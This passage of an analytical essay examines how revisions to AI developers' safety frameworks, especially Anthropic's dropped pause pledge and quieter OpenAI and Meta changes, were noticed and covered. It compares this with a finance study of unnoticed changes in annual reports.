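The delays for the last two may be overstated, since someone could have mentioned the changes earlier on social media. The table probably overstates how observant outsiders are, because it can't include changes that nobody has noticed yet. A fairer test would be to take all 118 changes in Zhu's dataset that the developers left out of their accounts entirely and search for earlier mentions of each. The share with a mention would be the detection rate for silent changes in those eight revisions.

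### One loud change and two quiet ones

Anthropic's decision to end its promise to pause received far more coverage than the changes by OpenAI and Meta at the bottom of the table. Based on interviews with company officials, *TIME* reported that Anthropic was dropping its central pledge. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic had dialed back its commitments, and Futurism wrote that the company might be "heading down the same path of its rivals". According to thezvi, almost all mainstream coverage presented the change as Anthropic abandoning or walking back its core safety promises.

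By contrast, OpenAI's readers had no changelog entry to alert them, and Meta's didn't even have a new version number.

This contrast doesn't prove that the announcement caused the coverage. The promise to pause was the best-known commitment in the field, and it was easy to explain. In AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West sums up the promise in one sentence, saying that Anthropic would stop building tools it could no longer control, whereas explaining why it matters that Meta deleted the words "match or" takes a paragraph. Anthropic was also in the news that week because it had refused the Pentagon's demand to let the military put its models to "all lawful uses". That dispute may have drawn reporters to Anthropic or crowded out stories about its safety policy. Transformer described the policy change as "buried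 among the news".

Comparing changes within a single revision removes some of these problems, since the company and the date are the same. Goldman and Kahn's *Fortune* story on OpenAI is a small example. Four of the people they quote discuss the removal of persuasion and two others react to the clause about rivals, both changes that OpenAI had announced. Only Adler raises the tests of fine-tuned models, which OpenAI's changelog had described as just "more detail" on its methods. The story doesn't mention the loss of guaranteed outside access, which the changelog also omitted. So attention roughly followed OpenAI's own account of the changes, although persuasion is also an easier subject for most readers.

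The same thing seems to have happened with Anthropic's version 3.0. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had dropped its nuclear and radiological thresholds, but the public argument was mostly about the pause. Thomas predicted this, writing that few people would discuss whether the new policy was any good. Thomas had three significant complaints about the policy and expected to see none of them on social media.

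### Whether candor costs more than silence

If companies attract criticism mainly for the changes they announce, they have a reason to announce less. One reader of thezvi's post similarly complained that people were punishing Anthropic for breaking its safety promises more than OpenAI for, in the reader's view, laughing at the idea of safety. The climate study gives some support to this worry, since the press covered only failures that companies had admitted.

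However, failing to announce a change can itself cause a scandal once someone discovers it. When The Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed the White House commitments from its website, the resulting stories included one from People of Color in Tech whose headline presents the secrecy as part of the offense, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic still stood by the commitments, so a short explanation at the time might have prevented the story.

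Close readers also gave Anthropic some credit for openness in 2026. thezvi thanked the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, and considered this more honest than breaking them silently later. But thezvi still held Anthropic responsible for breaking them.

Whether silence pays therefore depends on the chance of discovery. Suppose announcing a weakening costs a company 10 points of goodwill, while getting caught hiding it costs 30. Silence is cheaper on average if the chance of getting caught is below one in three:

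chance of getting caught × 30 < 10

Nobody knows the real numbers, and companies may not think about changelogs this way. But the calculation shows how watchdogs could encourage candor just by finding hidden changes more often, even if nobody got angrier at the companies that hide them.

A researcher could test whether announcing a change hurts a company more than making it silently. A panel would read the old and new wording of many changes and rate the importance of each, without being told which ones the company had announced. The researcher would then compare press coverage and public trust for announced and silent changes with similar ratings. If announced changes drew more criticism even after the silent ones became known, that would be good evidence that critics punish candor. If silent changes drew less criticism only because nobody had found them, the remedy would be better monitoring.

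### Consequences since 2025

The clearest harm to Anthropic is a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. One reader of thezvi's post had "given up entirely" on taking the company's statements at face value. thezvi argued that Anthropic should now say "intending" instead of "committed", because it had shown it could withdraw a commitment when circumstances changed. This could make Anthropic's future promises less useful to it, for example when it tries to persuade rivals to accept a joint rule. The lost trust may be recoverable, since thezvi promised to publicly admit the mistake if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause.

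Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's July index called the weakening of pause pledges "moving the goalposts". They still ranked Anthropic first, with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade.

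These grades can't show how much a company lost by weakening one promise. The reviewers used 37 indicators, so a company could offset a weaker pledge with better scores elsewhere, and if several leading companies weaken their promises together, their ranking may not change. The grades also can't show that xAI's silent revisions caused its fall, because they cover many other subjects and xAI didn't answer the institute's survey.

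Evidence from other groups is thinner:

- **The public.** No poll seems to have measured trust in a developer before and after a revision. A survey of 6,799 likely voters, which Transformer reported in the week of Anthropic's change, found that 62% of those in competitive House districts preferred a ban on AI development to no regulation, against 20% who preferred no regulation. But an advocacy group ran the survey, and it asked about laws, not about companies' promises.
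- **Customers.** No company is known to have lost a contract because it weakened its framework. Gallagher notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $20 billion in the weeks after the change. This makes a very large loss of business unlikely, but a smaller one could easily be invisible in such rapid growth.
- **Investors.** In the week that Anthropic dropped its promise, OpenAI raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion, ten months after its own revision. Investors evidently did not regard that revision as a serious obstacle, though nobody can say what they would have paid without it.
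- **Staff.** No resignation seems to have been publicly linked to a framework revision. Thomas wrote of feeling "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of Anthropic's first policy, but considered the new one a substantial improvement.
- **Regulators.** No penalty for a revision is known, and Gallagher doubts that California's maximum fine would deter anyone. At $1 million, it is less than a seven-hundred-thousandth of OpenAI's valuation.

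Rivals haven't clearly followed Anthropic either, since their later revisions both tightened and loosened commitments. Still, an issue of the AI Safety Newsletter, *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all now lacked robust commitments against releasing AI they judged highly dangerous. If so, customers and recruits who wanted such a commitment would have had no leading developer to switch to, which may be one reason the change did Anthropic so little harm.

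### What happens when investors don't compare versions

The best large study of unnoticed changes comes from finance, where share prices provide a daily measure of what investors believe. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2020) examined filings from 1995 to 2014 by US public companies, which must submit an annual report, called a 10-K, and shorter quarterly reports. Companies reuse most of the previous text, so a change in wording may reveal something new.

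The researchers compared each filing with the one from the same period a year earlier, using four measures of similarity. One of them, the Jaccard measure, divides the number of distinct words the two texts share by the number of distinct words in both combined. In their example, "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect worldwide demand to increase" share five of six distinct words, for a score of 0.83. "We expect demand to increase" and "We expect weakness in sales" share only "we" and "expect" out of eight, for a score of 0.25.

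Each month, the researchers sorted companies into five groups by how much their text had changed. They calculated the return from buying shares in the group that had changed least and betting against the group that had changed most, holding each position for three months. After adjusting for known risk factors, this strategy earned 0.34 to 0.58 percentage points a month, or up to about 7% a year. When the groups were based on changes in the section on risks, it earned 1.88 points a month.

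Share prices barely moved when the companies published the filings. The gap opened over the following months, as news and earnings revealed the problems, and it did not reverse. Changes in the text also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies.

In its report for 2008, for example, the medical company Baxter warned that "additional charges" related to one of its infusion pumps were possible. A year later, it warned of "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". The shares didn't react to the new report in February 2010. About two months later, the *New York Times* reported that regulators were tightening the rules for such pumps, and then that Baxter was recalling its own. The shares fell more than 20% in the two weeks around the articles.

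To check whether inattention was the cause, Cohen and colleagues used the government's records of who had downloaded each filing. When more investors downloaded both the current report and the previous one, prices reacted more strongly at publication and the delayed effect was smaller. Investors also handled changes better when the text itself made the comparison, with phrases such as "compared to last year". This finding is the most useful one for safety documents because it suggests that readers respond to changes when someone shows them the old and new versions together.

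### Later tests of the result

*Attentive Options Traders* (2026) presents evidence that some specialist traders do notice changes to companies' annual reports. When companies changed their reports more, the price of options that pay out if a share falls sharply rose relative to other options, which suggests that these traders had read the changes and were buying protection. The delayed effect on share prices occurred mainly in stocks with tradable options, so obstacles to trading, and not only inattention, may have kept the information from reaching share prices.

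*From Text to Alpha* (2025) offers a less direct test by tracking changes in the performance measures that companies discuss on calls with investors. The paper reports a significant abnormal return of −0.52% using a large language model, but no significant return using a simpler method. The simpler method treated a company's total revenue and its revenue from one product as the same measure, while the language model distinguished them. A monitor for safety frameworks could fail in the same way if it treated all "external testing" as one commitment.

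Sun, a student researcher, simulated buying shares in large US companies with stable filings between January 2020 and June 2026. The strategy's risk-adjusted score was slightly higher than the market's, at 0.558 against 0.533. But only 9 of the 25 settings Sun tried beat the market, and the strategy never bet against companies that had changed their text. The result is weak evidence either way about whether the original effect persists.

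### What carries over to safety documents

The finding about attention probably applies to safety frameworks too, since comparing two long documents is tedious whatever their subject. If anything, the problem should be worse for frameworks, because investors can make money by reading carefully and most readers of a framework can't.

The finding that changes to annual reports predict trouble is much less certain to apply to safety frameworks. Cohen and colleagues classified 86% of the textual changes as negative, and they suggest that fear of lawsuits pushes companies to disclose bad news. A new warning in an annual report therefore often signals a problem the company already knows about. A company that loosens a safety promise may expect to break it, but it may instead be fixing a bad rule or copying the language of a new law.

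Word counts are also a poor guide to the importance of a promise. Google changed "updated" to "reviewed" in the sentence "The framework will be updated at least once a year." The two versions have a Jaccard score of 9 ÷ 11 = 0.82, almost the same as when "worldwide" is added to a sales forecast. The score doesn't show whether a company strengthened or weakened a promise, so a person or a capable model still has to read the change.

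AI researchers could run a similar test by checking whether companies that silently weakened more commitments later had more safety incidents or broke more of their remaining rules. The test would show little today because only twelve revisions by seven developers have been traced. It would also need a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on the companies' disclosures, because a company that leaves changes out of its changelog might not report incidents either.
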